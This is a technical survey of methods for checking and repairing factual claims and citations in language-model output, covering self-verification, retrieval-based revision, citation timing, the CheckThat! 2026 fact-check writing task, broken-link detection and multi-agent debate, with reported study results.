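All three could be true and the method could still fail, because everything depends on how often each thing happens. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, give a formula for any procedure that flags claims and rewrites them. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier formulas, it is

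$$e_1 = e_0(1-dr) + (1-e_0)fb$$

Here e₀ and e₁ are the shares of claims that are wrong before and after the procedure. The procedure flags a share d of the wrong claims and corrects a share r of those flagged. It also flags a share f of the right claims and makes a share b of those flagged wrong. When a model checks itself from memory, d is roughly how often its second answer differs from a wrong first one. If the second answer repeats the error, the procedure doesn't flag it, however carefully the developer separates the prompts.

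### Are narrow questions easier?

The main evidence from Dhuliawala and colleagues is that only about 17% of the names in Llama's Wikidata lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly. The tasks differ, though, because the model has to get from a city to the people born there to write the list, and from a person to a birthplace to check it. Lists are close to an ideal case for self-checking because testing a candidate is much easier than thinking of one, whereas checking a date in a biography is not much easier than recalling it.

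Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, made the fairer comparison. They asked 16 open models with up to 12 billion parameters 3,000 factual questions, each once alone and once as part of a five-part question. Almost every model was more accurate when the question stood alone, so the premise holds. But for 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was right both times or, more often, wrong both times. That leaves at most about a quarter of facts where one answer could be used to correct the other, and the long answer was the correct one in some of those.

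A model can give two different wrong answers to the same question. In one example, a model dated a war to "264 to 241 AD" in a long answer and to "264 to 243 BCE" when asked the question separately. The correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE. A self-check would reveal the conflict, but neither answer would provide the correct dates.

The reason long answers contain more errors seems to depend on the task. In the five-part questions, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth, which suggests that the length of the task itself lowers accuracy. In free writing, the model chooses what to include, and *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes most of the decline to the model running out of facts it knows. Errors spread only weakly from one statement to the next. Asking about a fact separately can undo the effect of a crowded prompt, but it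 can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Does hiding the draft help?

With Llama 65B, factored answering scored only 2.9 points higher than the joint variant on biographies. The explicit comparison in factor-and-revise added another 7.7 points.

Models do treat their own words differently from other people's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then measured how often the model went on to reach the right answer. The "blind spot" is

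$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}$$

A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors but only 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without training in reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89%. In reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, the blind spot was small or absent. Tsui traces it to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and correcting it.

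Most of those errors were planted, often in arithmetic simple enough for the model to do correctly. When Tsui took errors that models had made by themselves and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. The errors a model has to find when checking its own draft are mostly of this unplanted kind.

Reviewing a draft in a fresh session is another way to separate checking from writing. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 of 28.6%, against 27.1% for a single review in the original session, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper had reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions, which disappeared once Song averaged the runs and left out a run whose records could not be verified. Reviewing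 twice in the original session had a lower F1 than either, at 21.7%. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a related experiment in which a second round of review produced 62% more false alarms.

Hiding the whole draft from a strong model may even remove useful evidence. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer 500 factual questions, of which it got 23% right. They then asked various models to judge the answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, judged more accurately with the reasoning, and its share of correct verdicts rose from 76% to 84%. But on questions that combine several facts, seeing the reasoning lowered Sonnet's accuracy from 85% to 78%. Still, the worry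 about copying that motivated factored answering in 2023 seems to apply most to weak models.

### When the same mistake comes back

The most serious problem for self-checking is a wrong answer that the model gives whenever it is asked. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such errors by sampling 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer, they called the error self-consistent. As models grew to around 70 billion parameters, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly.

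Methods that look for disagreement between answers don't work when the model repeats the same wrong answer. One of them ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 82% to 92% of the time when the model's errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when the errors were consistent, and guessing would give 50%. Chain-of-Verification rewords the question instead of repeating it, which may expose a few of these consistent errors but is unlikely to find most of them.

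Reasoning seems to make the problem both smaller and harder. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so that nothing else differed. For each problem, he measured the chance that two wrong answers would be the same:

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that gave the particular wrong answer a. With four wrong answers, three of them identical, C is 1/2. Switching reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons, for instance from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of competition mathematics. It also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which they failed more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%. So a reasoning model leaves fewer errors to find, but each one is more likely to turn up again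 in the check. The tests covered mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and open factual questions could behave differently.

When a model lacks knowledge, its answers sometimes vary between attempts. Polat and colleagues found that eight attempts at the formula of a rare chemical compound usually gave several different results, so checking for disagreement caught 86% of the errors. But the correct formula was usually not among the eight. For numerical properties, disagreement was a poor sign of error. Claude Sonnet 5's estimates of one property varied so much between attempts that a disagreement test flagged 94% of its correct answers.

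### Tests on newer models

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, report the most favourable recent results for Chain-of-Verification. Averaged across models from 2024 and early 2025, accuracy improved on six of seven datasets, mostly by two to ten points. The largest gain was on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 18.6% to 37.4%. GPQA normally offers four options, so a starting score below 25% suggests that something besides knowledge, perhaps the answer format, lowered the models' scores. The paper lists one call per answer, so the method tested was apparently closer to the joint variant than to the factored one.

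A more informative test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the datasets and counted repairs and damage separately. The method corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of right ones. In the formula above, dr is 0.408 and fb is 0.075, so the method helps only if

$$0.408\,e_0 > 0.075\,(1-e_0)$$

which requires the model to be wrong more than about 16% of the time. On HotpotQA, the most factual of the three datasets, the model was already right on 88% of questions. The rates there were better (52.1% repaired, 6.7% spoiled), but they would still leave its overall accuracy almost exactly where it started. As with deleting flagged claims, the damage weighs more as the drafts improve.

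Tie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain little from methods like this, but their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. It comes largely from DeepSeek-V3, which Tsui treats as the non-reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B, which does reason at length, improved on most datasets.

The toughest test so far is the chemistry and materials study by Polat and colleagues, published in July 2026. They gave 528 prompts to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The table gives error rates, pooled over the four models, for molecular formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and space groups (the symmetry of a crystal). It excludes responses without a definite, readable answer.

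| Method | Formulas | Formation energies | Space groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.7% | 31.3% | 5.8% |
| Chain-of-Verification, no tools | 18.8% | 29.5% | 6.0% |
| Database checks | 4% | 24% | No significant change |

Polat and colleagues count the second row as no improvement. The 29.5% already includes a correction for minus signs that the grading program had misread. They used four calls per response, which suggests that one prompt answered all the checking questions, as in the two-step variant. Full factoring might do slightly better, though it would not give a model the formula of a recently developed drug. A simpler instruction to criticise and revise the answer did worse, making 55 correct formation energies wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones. Misread minus signs may account for some of the 55, since the researchers did not correct for them here.

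The database checks worked differently. A program extracted each value from the model's answer, looked it up, and gave the model the reference value only if the two disagreed. The model then repaired 80% to 97% of the errors that the program flagged. Results varied mainly because the program missed so many errors of some kinds. It flagged 82% of wrong formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies. For formulas, the equation predicts a final error rate of

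$$0.22\,(1-0.82\times 0.97)\approx 4.5\%$$

if damage to right answers is negligible, which is close to the 4% observed.

These results look better than a typical user could expect, for two reasons. First, the same databases supplied both the corrections and the answer key, so the references were right by definition. Second, nearly all the improvement in formulas came from the two open models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1% and DeepSeek's from 20% to 2%, while GPT-5.5's started at 1%, which left almost nothing to fix. The checks did use fewer model calls than Chain-of-Verification, averaging 1.75 per response.

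### What a second look needs

According to Song, a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction. The Wikidata lists fit that exception because an easy question about each name can rule it out. On other tasks, the model usually needs information it did not use the first time to correct itself.

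That information may already be in the prompt. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) examined eight damaging mistakes by a game-playing agent, and in six of them the agent had misread or wrongly compared evidence from its own tools. Adding a note that stated the missed fact made a good next step more likely, but adding five sentences of advice to check did not. Over whole games, a larger package that included such notes made no detectable difference to the average score (19.19 with it and 18.84 without).

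Training may help more than prompting. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) presents VeriFY, which trains a model on worked examples of checking a fact and deciding whether to stand by it. The method masks the false statements in those examples so that the model does not learn to repeat them. Models trained this way gave fewer wrong answers and lost few correct ones, whereas the methods they were compared with reduced errors mostly by declining to answer.

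## Checking and repairing a draft against retrieved sources

A model that checks its draft from memory may repeat the wrong year for the reef's listing. If the prompt for the check includes source A, which gives the year as 1981, the model only has to notice that the draft has 1983. But if the search finds nothing relevant, or finds a page with the wrong year, the system may leave a mistake in place or add a new one.

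When the evidence doesn't support a claim, a system can do one of four things. The table shows what each would do to the faulty reef sentence.

| Repair | Result | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "The Great Barrier Reef was listed by UNESCO in 1981 [A] and has lost half its coral since 1995 [B]." | A reliable source contradicts the claim |
| Recite | "The Great Barrier Reef was listed by UNESCO in 1983 [F] and has lost half its coral since 1995 [B]." | The claim is right but the citation is wrong |
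| Soften | "The Great Barrier Reef was listed by UNESCO in the early 1980s [A] and has lost half its coral since 1995 [B]." | The source supports only a weaker claim |
| Delete | "The Great Barrier Reef has lost half its coral since 1995 [B]." | No source supports any version of the claim |

Re-citing means keeping the words and finding another source for them. Here it is the worst choice, because document F would have to contain the same wrong date, and the false claim would then have full support. It would be the right choice if the draft said 1981 but cited the coral survey. Softening the claim would make it true, but vagueness is unnecessary because source A gives the exact year.

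### Research, then revise: RARR

The best-known early system of this kind is RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), which Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built on Google's PaLM model. It takes a finished text from any model and works through five steps:

1. Ask. PaLM writes questions that cover everything in the text that needs checking. It does this three times, and the system keeps all the questions.
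2. Search. For each question, the system retrieves five web pages, cuts them into passages of four sentences and keeps the most relevant passage.
3. Compare. PaLM works out what answer the text implies and what answer the passage implies, and decides whether they agree.
4. Edit. If they disagree, PaLM picks out the words at fault and changes them. The system rejects very large edits.
5. Report. The system attaches up to five passages as evidence.

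For the reef sentence, the question "When did UNESCO list the Great Barrier Reef?" would lead to 1981, and the edit would change one number.

Phrasing the search as a neutral question matters. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches of any US state. When the researchers used that sentence as the search query, they got an article that repeated the claim. When they searched for "Which state produces the most peaches?" instead, they found a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California.

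The comparison in step 3 also prevents unwarranted edits. In a test without it, the system edited a draft that attributed the crown-of-thorns starfish's arrival at the Great Barrier Reef to ocean currents. The system changed "ocean currents" to "ballast water" because it had found a page that called ballast water a major route for non-native marine species. The page was about such species in general and did not contradict the draft.

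An editor could get a perfect attribution score by throwing the draft away and pasting in a retrieved document. Gao, Dai and colleagues therefore also scored how much of the original text x survived in the revision y:

$$\text{preservation}=I\cdot\max\left(1-\frac{d(x,y)}{|x|},\,0\right)$$

Here, I is 1 if human judges thought the revision completely kept the original intent and 0 otherwise, d is the number of single-character changes needed to get from x to y, and |x| is the length of x. The next table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia, when both use the same retrieved evidence.

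| Original text | RARR: sentences with full support | RARR: intent kept | EFEC: sentences with full support | EFEC: intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% |
| Chains of reasoning | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% |

EFEC scored higher for support largely by shrinking a passage to one sentence, which is easier to support than several. RARR kept the text but still left more than half of the sentences without full support. One reason is that it tends to keep claims it finds no evidence for, whether they are made up or too obvious for anyone to have written about. When the researchers edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until everything had support, the preservation score was still 88%, so better results were possible.

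Better searching seems to help more than better editing. Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate*, reran RARR on newer models and compared it with their own system, FIDES, which splits the draft into facts and searches for each one. On everyday factual questions answered by GPT-3.5, the automatic attribution score before any editing was 0.51 with RARR's evidence and 0.67 with FIDES's. Editing then added only 0.05 for RARR and 0.02 for FIDES. FIDES also pools the evidence for all the facts in a sentence, which probably accounts for part of its lead. Because it searches with the draft's own statements, it could have the peach problem, which wouldn't show up in an attribution score.

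### Testing before the final rewrite: VeriCite

RARR edits a draft in place. VeriCite, which Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, tested on five open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, collects statements that pass an entailment test and writes a new answer from them. It has three stages:

1. Initial answer. The model reads the question and five retrieved passages and writes an answer with citations. The system splits the answer into statements. For a statement s that cites the passages R, it keeps s only if φ(R, s) = 1, where φ is the entailment model from earlier sections.
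2. Evidence from each passage. The model decides whether each passage is useful for the question. If it is, the model answers again from that passage alone. The system keeps each statement that the passage entails and labels it with the passage's number, so the model has no citation to choose.
3. Final answer. The model receives all the surviving statements with their citations, along with the original passages. It puts the statements in order, removes repetition and merges citations. Its instructions are to leave the meaning alone.

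If the system treats the faulty reef sentence as one statement, the first stage deletes all of it, including the correct claim about coral. The second stage can recover what was lost by answering from each source separately. Source A should give 1981, source B should give the coral loss, and the last stage can join the two into the correct sentence.

Qian and colleagues compared VeriCite with, among other methods, a plain prompt that asks the model to cite as it writes. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, on a scale of 0 to 100:

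| Questions | Correctness: plain prompt | Correctness: VeriCite | Citation F1: plain prompt | Citation F1: VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous factual questions | 38.4 | 41.6 | 69.5 | 77.7 |
| Questions that call for an explanation | 12.8 | 10.6 | 38.3 | 59.1 |
| Questions that combine facts (HotpotQA) | 43.6 | 42.4 | 35.8 | 45.7 |
| Harder questions of that kind (MuSiQue) | 12.2 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 21.3 |

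Across all questions, citation F1 rose by 6 to 12 points, depending on the model, and correctness changed by less than one point. Correctness on the explanation questions fell for all five models, perhaps because an answer built from separately tested statements leaves out the material that links them. APO, a method that trains the model to cite, gave more correct answers than VeriCite with two of the five models, but its citations were much worse.

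Nearly all of the improvement in citations came from the entailment test. Without it, but with the three stages kept, Llama's correctness on the ambiguous questions stayed at 41.6, but its citation F1 fell to 68.9, slightly below the plain prompt's score. F1 also varied with the verifier. On a sample of 200 questions, it was 80.1 with the entailment model, 79.2 with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and 73.0 when Llama checked its own statements.

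These gains may be somewhat inflated. VeriCite's entailment model is TRUE, which the ALCE benchmark's standard scoring program also uses. If Qian and colleagues kept that program, the same model both filtered the statements and graded them, as in the RSAT experiment.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

VeriCite adds citations before writing the final text, while other systems add them to a finished draft. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, nearly always with Llama 3.1 8B. They measured correctness, which combines precision and recall against a list of reference citations, and coverage, the share of the reference citations that appear in the response. The table shows the results for the basic methods that use retrieval.

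| Dataset | Correctness: while writing | Correctness: afterwards | Coverage: while writing | Coverage: afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Adding citations after writing gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets, but lower correctness on three of them. The trade-off was largest among the more elaborate methods on FEVER, where citing while writing had a correctness of 0.94 and a coverage of 0.27, while citing afterwards had a correctness of 0.77 and a coverage of 0.74. On ALCE, the more elaborate method that cited afterwards did better on both measures.

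Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations after the text is written for most high-stakes uses, and citing while writing when precision matters most. Human raters judged responses from all the methods and found every claim supported in 78% of those with citations added afterwards and in 69% of the other responses.

This looks like the opposite of the ALCE result in the first section, where recall fell sharply when the system attached passages after writing its answers. But ChatGPT wrote those answers from memory, so often no passage matched them. A system that adds citations last can still have the sources available while it writes. The two studies also measured different things, since ALCE doesn't use a list of reference citations.

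The exact numbers from Saxena and colleagues warrant caution. The method that cited afterwards without retrieval scored 0.88 for correctness on ALCE, far above every method with retrieval, and the paper doesn't explain why. The tasks also differed slightly between methods. For example, on FEVER, the methods that cited afterwards received a fixed statement, while the others had to generate it. The benefit of retrieval is easier to trust. On FEVER, it raised the correctness of citing while writing from 0.27 to 0.77.

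### Writing a whole fact-check: CheckThat! 2026

Professional fact-checkers must write an article explaining their verdict, which takes more than attaching a source to each sentence. CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, added this task in 2026. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system receives a claim, the verdict and the documents that the human fact-checkers consulted, and must write a full article with citations. The final test had 1,158 claims, with an average of about eight documents each.

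The ranking used the average of four scores. The entailment score measures how far the article and the professional one support each other. Citation recall is close to the ALCE version. Citation precision is stricter, because a sentence scores 1 only if its citations fully support it and removing any one of them would leave it without full support. Evidence coverage is the share of the supplied documents that the article cites. Struß and colleagues had planned to count only correctly cited documents, but the final measure counted any document whose address appeared in a citation, whether or not it supported anything.

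SourceMinds, the entry that Hasan, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026*, describe, retrieves short passages, plans the article and writes it with the open model Qwen2.5-32B. If the draft has very few citations or an uncited factual sentence, the model also revises it. A program then goes over the citations in three passes:

1. It removes any citation whose address is not among the supplied documents.
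2. For each factual sentence without a citation, it finds the three most similar passages and adds a citation if an entailment model gives one of them a score above 0.5.
3. Where a sentence has several citations, it removes one if the others still support the sentence and the entailment score changes by no more than 0.05.

No pass removes a citation for failing to support its sentence unless another citation supports that sentence. The faulty reef sentence already has citations, both addresses are valid, and neither citation is redundant, so the program would leave the wrong date and its citation as they are. The third pass also deletes useful second sources, which the competition's precision score rewards.

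Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their program repairs badly formatted citations and replaces file names with web addresses. If the article mentions a document without citing it, the program adds the citation at the end. It also lists the documents that an earlier step rejected as empty or irrelevant, describing them as sources that the system consulted but could not access. Truong and Tian acknowledge that these additions are meant to raise the automatic scores and that the program doesn't check whether the cited documents support the text.

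The official baseline is GPT-5-mini with a single prompt.

| Score | Baseline | SourceMinds | DS@GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment with the professional article | 0.298 | 0.245 | 0.295 |
| Citation precision | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0.240 |
| Citation recall | 0.240 | 0.339 | 0.276 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.329 | 0.394 | 0.902 |
| Average of the four | 0.272 | 0.329 | 0.428 |

DS@GT came third of nine teams, almost entirely because of coverage. Without coverage, its average would be 0.270, compared with 0.307 for SourceMinds and 0.254 for the baseline. SourceMinds therefore ranked below DS@GT, which cited nearly everything, even though SourceMinds' citations were better supported. The sentence about inaccessible sources can be false, because some of those files contained readable text that the program had judged too dissimilar to the claim.

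Hasan and colleagues did not run SourceMinds without the three passes, so how much the passes contributed to its scores is unknown. The system's writing prompt, which requires a citation for every factual sentence, could account for much of the gain. Even with the passes, about two-thirds of its cited sentences lacked full support. Its entailment score was also below the baseline's, which Hasan and colleagues attribute to articles that cite relevant facts but don't build the argument from those facts to the verdict. The articles were also only 250 to 450 words long, while the professional ones averaged about 2,100, and that alone would make it hard to cover everything in the reference.

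### What a program can settle without judgment

Some questions about a citation need no entailment model, because a simple program can answer them.

| Question | What the program does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Does the address exist? | Requests the page | The site may block programs, or the page may be about something else |
| Does the quotation match? | Looks for the same words in the source | Different punctuation can hide a match, and an exact quotation can still mislead out of context |
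| Is the number in the source? | Looks for the number in the text | The number may refer to something else, or the source may express it differently |

The number check would catch the error in the reef sentence, as long as "1983" appears nowhere in source A. If A also mentioned a storm in 1983, the wrong date would pass. The check could raise a false alarm about the coral, because the draft has "half" and the source has "50%". It also would not find a total that readers have to add up from figures in the source.

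These checks take little effort, so it makes sense to run them first. Other questions need a person or a verifier, with the error rates described earlier. For example, a string search cannot determine whether a survey of mostly shallow reefs supports a claim about the whole Great Barrier Reef.

The address check has the best evidence behind it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (April 2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch released urlhealth, an 83-line program that requests each cited address. If the server reports that the page doesn't exist, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An archived copy means the page once existed and has since gone. If there is no copy, the program labels the address a likely hallucination. That label can be wrong because the archive never saved some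 real pages.

The researchers gave the program to three models as a tool, and the models could replace bad addresses before finishing their answers to 435 expert-written questions. The share of addresses that the program confirmed as broken fell sharply:

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

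The true rates with the tool are probably a little higher. The program could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked it or had a paywall. When the researchers opened a sample of 600 unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, it adds one or two percentage points to the figures in the last column.

A model also has to act on what the tool reports. In an early trial, the small model gpt-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work. The program also doesn't check the page's content, so a model could replace a dead link with a live one unrelated to the claim. Rao and colleagues list invented quotations as a separate problem that still needs systematic study.

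### When the repair makes things worse

An edit can correct one statement but leave another that depended on the error. RARR correctly changed the number of Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four, but kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR can also introduce errors by misinterpreting a source. A draft correctly stated that the police drama *In the Heat of the Night* ran on NBC from 1988. RARR found a page promoting the show on MeTV, a channel that airs reruns, and changed NBC to MeTV, which made the sentence false even though it came with a source.

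Rewriting a whole answer gives the model more opportunities to add untested claims. VeriCite tests its statements before the final rewrite but not after it, and the model has the original passages during the rewrite, so it can add details that the entailment model never tested. With Llama 3 8B, the final answers to the ambiguous factual questions had a citation recall of 81%, so about a fifth of the final statements were not fully supported by their citations, even though every statement that went into the rewrite had passed the test. The model may have added new claims, and it may also have dropped or misplaced citations when it merged sentences. Qian and colleagues did not separate these two causes.

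A rewrite can easily add a claim. Suppose the model has two sound statements, that UNESCO listed the Great Barrier Reef in 1981 and that the reef has lost half its coral since 1995, and joins them as "Since UNESCO listed it in 1981, the Great Barrier Reef has lost half its coral". The new sentence starts the loss 14 years too early, which neither source supports. Running the verifier again on the final text would catch some of these errors, and the system could then go back to the statements it had already tested.

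A more basic failure occurs when the model makes up the evidence. *Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) proposes VeriFact-CoT. The model drafts an answer and writes questions about it, as in Chain-of-Verification, but then "simulates" the research. Without searching for anything, it writes evidence for each claim and a plausible source, such as a report title or a hypothetical web address. Finally, it revises the answer and cites these sources.

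García and colleagues report large gains in accuracy and citation quality but describe the results as "fabricated", so the results are not evidence that the method works. They also acknowledge that the simulated check can invent sources and that the revision can introduce new mistakes.

For the reef, such a model might confirm 1983 from memory and cite a UNESCO report that it never opened. This is worse than an ordinary self-check because it presents the mistake as a document's finding. An address check would catch the citation only if the report didn't exist. If the report were real, someone would have to open it and look for the date.

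## Several agents discussing a claim until they agree

A model that checks its own draft may repeat a mistake, but other agents may catch it if they don't all make the same one. Du, Li and colleagues described a simple way to organise this in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Their method, peer debate, has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
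2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, along with its own, and writes an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common final answer wins.

Suppose a user asks three agents when UNESCO listed the Great Barrier Reef. Two answer 1981 and one answers 1983. In the next round, the third agent reads the other two answers and may well switch to 1981. If two agents had started with 1983, the same process could have led the remaining agent to abandon the correct date, 1981. The agents can all run on the same model, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

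Majority voting stops after step 1, so no agent sees another's answer. Cross-examination gives the agents different jobs. In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen, Hamri and colleagues had one model make a claim and a second model question it, basing follow-up questions on the earlier answers. The second model then decided whether the claim was right. If the claim was that UNESCO listed the reef in 1983, the examiner might ask how long the reef had been on the list in 2000. An answer of 19 years would contradict the claim, but an answer of 17 years would agree with it even though the date is wrong.

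Du and colleagues reported that having agents debate each other improved their arithmetic, factual answers and biographies. Those agents worked from memory, whereas the next two systems give agents documents to argue about.

### One agent for each document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a system called MADAM-RAG for searches that return conflicting documents. They give the example of asking when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third wrongly gives 1998. A good answer includes 1963 and 1956, identifies which man each year belongs to, and leaves out 1998.

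The system works as follows:

1. Each agent receives one document and answers from that document alone.
2. An aggregator, which is another call to the model, reads all the answers. It writes a combined answer and explains how it dealt with any conflicts.
3. Each agent reads the combined answer and the explanation, looks at its own document again, and keeps or changes its answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no agent changes its answer, up to a maximum of three rounds. The aggregator then writes the final answer.

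With one agent per document, the agents still discuss a finding that appears in only one document. For the reef, one agent would have the survey that found a loss of half the coral, and another would have the one that found a loss of a quarter. The aggregator could then report both findings.

Wang and colleagues used three test sets. A subset of FaithEval has 1,000 questions with documents that contain planted errors. From AmbigDocs they took 1,000 questions about names that several people or things share. They built the third set, RAMDocs, to combine both problems. Its 500 questions come with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer and the rest are wrong or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it gives every valid answer and none of the planted wrong ones. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

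| Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 26.7% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| All documents in one prompt | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Astute RAG, which groups documents that agree and picks the most reliable group | 37.1% | 46.8% | 31.8% |
| MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |

MADAM-RAG also came first on all three datasets with two other models. With Llama, however, it beat a single prompt on RAMDocs by only nine questions out of 500.

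Much of MADAM-RAG's improvement on FaithEval came before any discussion. It beat the single prompt by 15.8 points, and 10.5 of those came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers once. The second and third rounds added the other 5.3. Discussion helped more without the aggregator, when the system just joined the agents' answers together and going from one round to three added 21.1 points.

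The comparison also favours MADAM-RAG by giving it more computation. With five or six documents and three rounds, it can make about 20 model calls, while the single prompt needs one.

In another test, Wang and colleagues added one to three documents that promoted a wrong answer. MADAM-RAG remained more accurate than the other methods, but its accuracy also fell. A planted error reads like any other text, so the aggregator can recognise it only by comparing it with the other documents or with what the model already knows.

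### Agents with different search tools

Fact-checking researchers often test their systems on FEVER, which Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues released in 2018. It has about 185,000 claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and each claim is supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. AVeriTeC, which Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos released in 2023, is closer to real fact-checking because its roughly 4,500 claims come from professional fact-checkers and its evidence comes from the web. It also has a fourth verdict for claims that have conflicting evidence or rely on cherry-picking.

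Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, used samples from both to test a debate in which the agents search for evidence as they go. One agent searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. For each claim:

1. Each agent writes a search query, reads the top three results and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. The system scores each response for faithfulness and relevance.
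3. If the verdicts match and both agents score highly enough, the debate ends.
4. Otherwise, each agent reads the other's response, decides whether to change its query, searches again and gives a new verdict.
5. If three rounds pass without an acceptable agreement, a judge agent reads the whole debate and the average scores, and chooses the verdict.

Faithfulness is the share of statements in a response that the retrieved documents support. To measure relevance, a model writes questions that the response could answer, and a program calculates how similar they are to the original question. An agent must score at least 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. Jeong and colleagues chose these thresholds after looking at how the scores were distributed.

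The next table shows accuracy with GPT-4o-mini. The average also includes two other sets of claims, FEVEROUS and FAVIQ.

| Method | FEVER | AVeriTeC | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no search | 62.0% | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| MAD, a debate from memory | 71.0% | 36.0% | 52.9% |
| MADKE, a debate with one search beforehand | 72.0% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| Tool-MAD | 73.0% | 62.0% | 71.0% |

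On AVeriTeC, evidence made far more difference than debate, and debate from memory scored only three points higher than a single agent. With Llama 3.3 70B, debate from memory did worse than the model alone on all four datasets.

Each result is based on only 200 claims, so the margin of error is about six points either way. Tool-MAD's lead over MADKE on FEVER is two claims. The AVeriTeC scores have a further problem, because the published prompts offer the agents only three verdicts and leave out the one for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence.

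Jeong and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately and found that having two different tools mattered most. Two agents that both searched Wikipedia scored 67.5% on FEVER and 56.5% on AVeriTeC, and two that both searched the web scored 67.0% and 55.5%. A pair with one of each scored 73.0% and 62.0%. Letting the agents change their queries added 2.0 points on FEVER, 1.0 on AVeriTeC and nothing on FAVIQ. The faithfulness and relevance scores improved results on every dataset, by up to 4.5 points.

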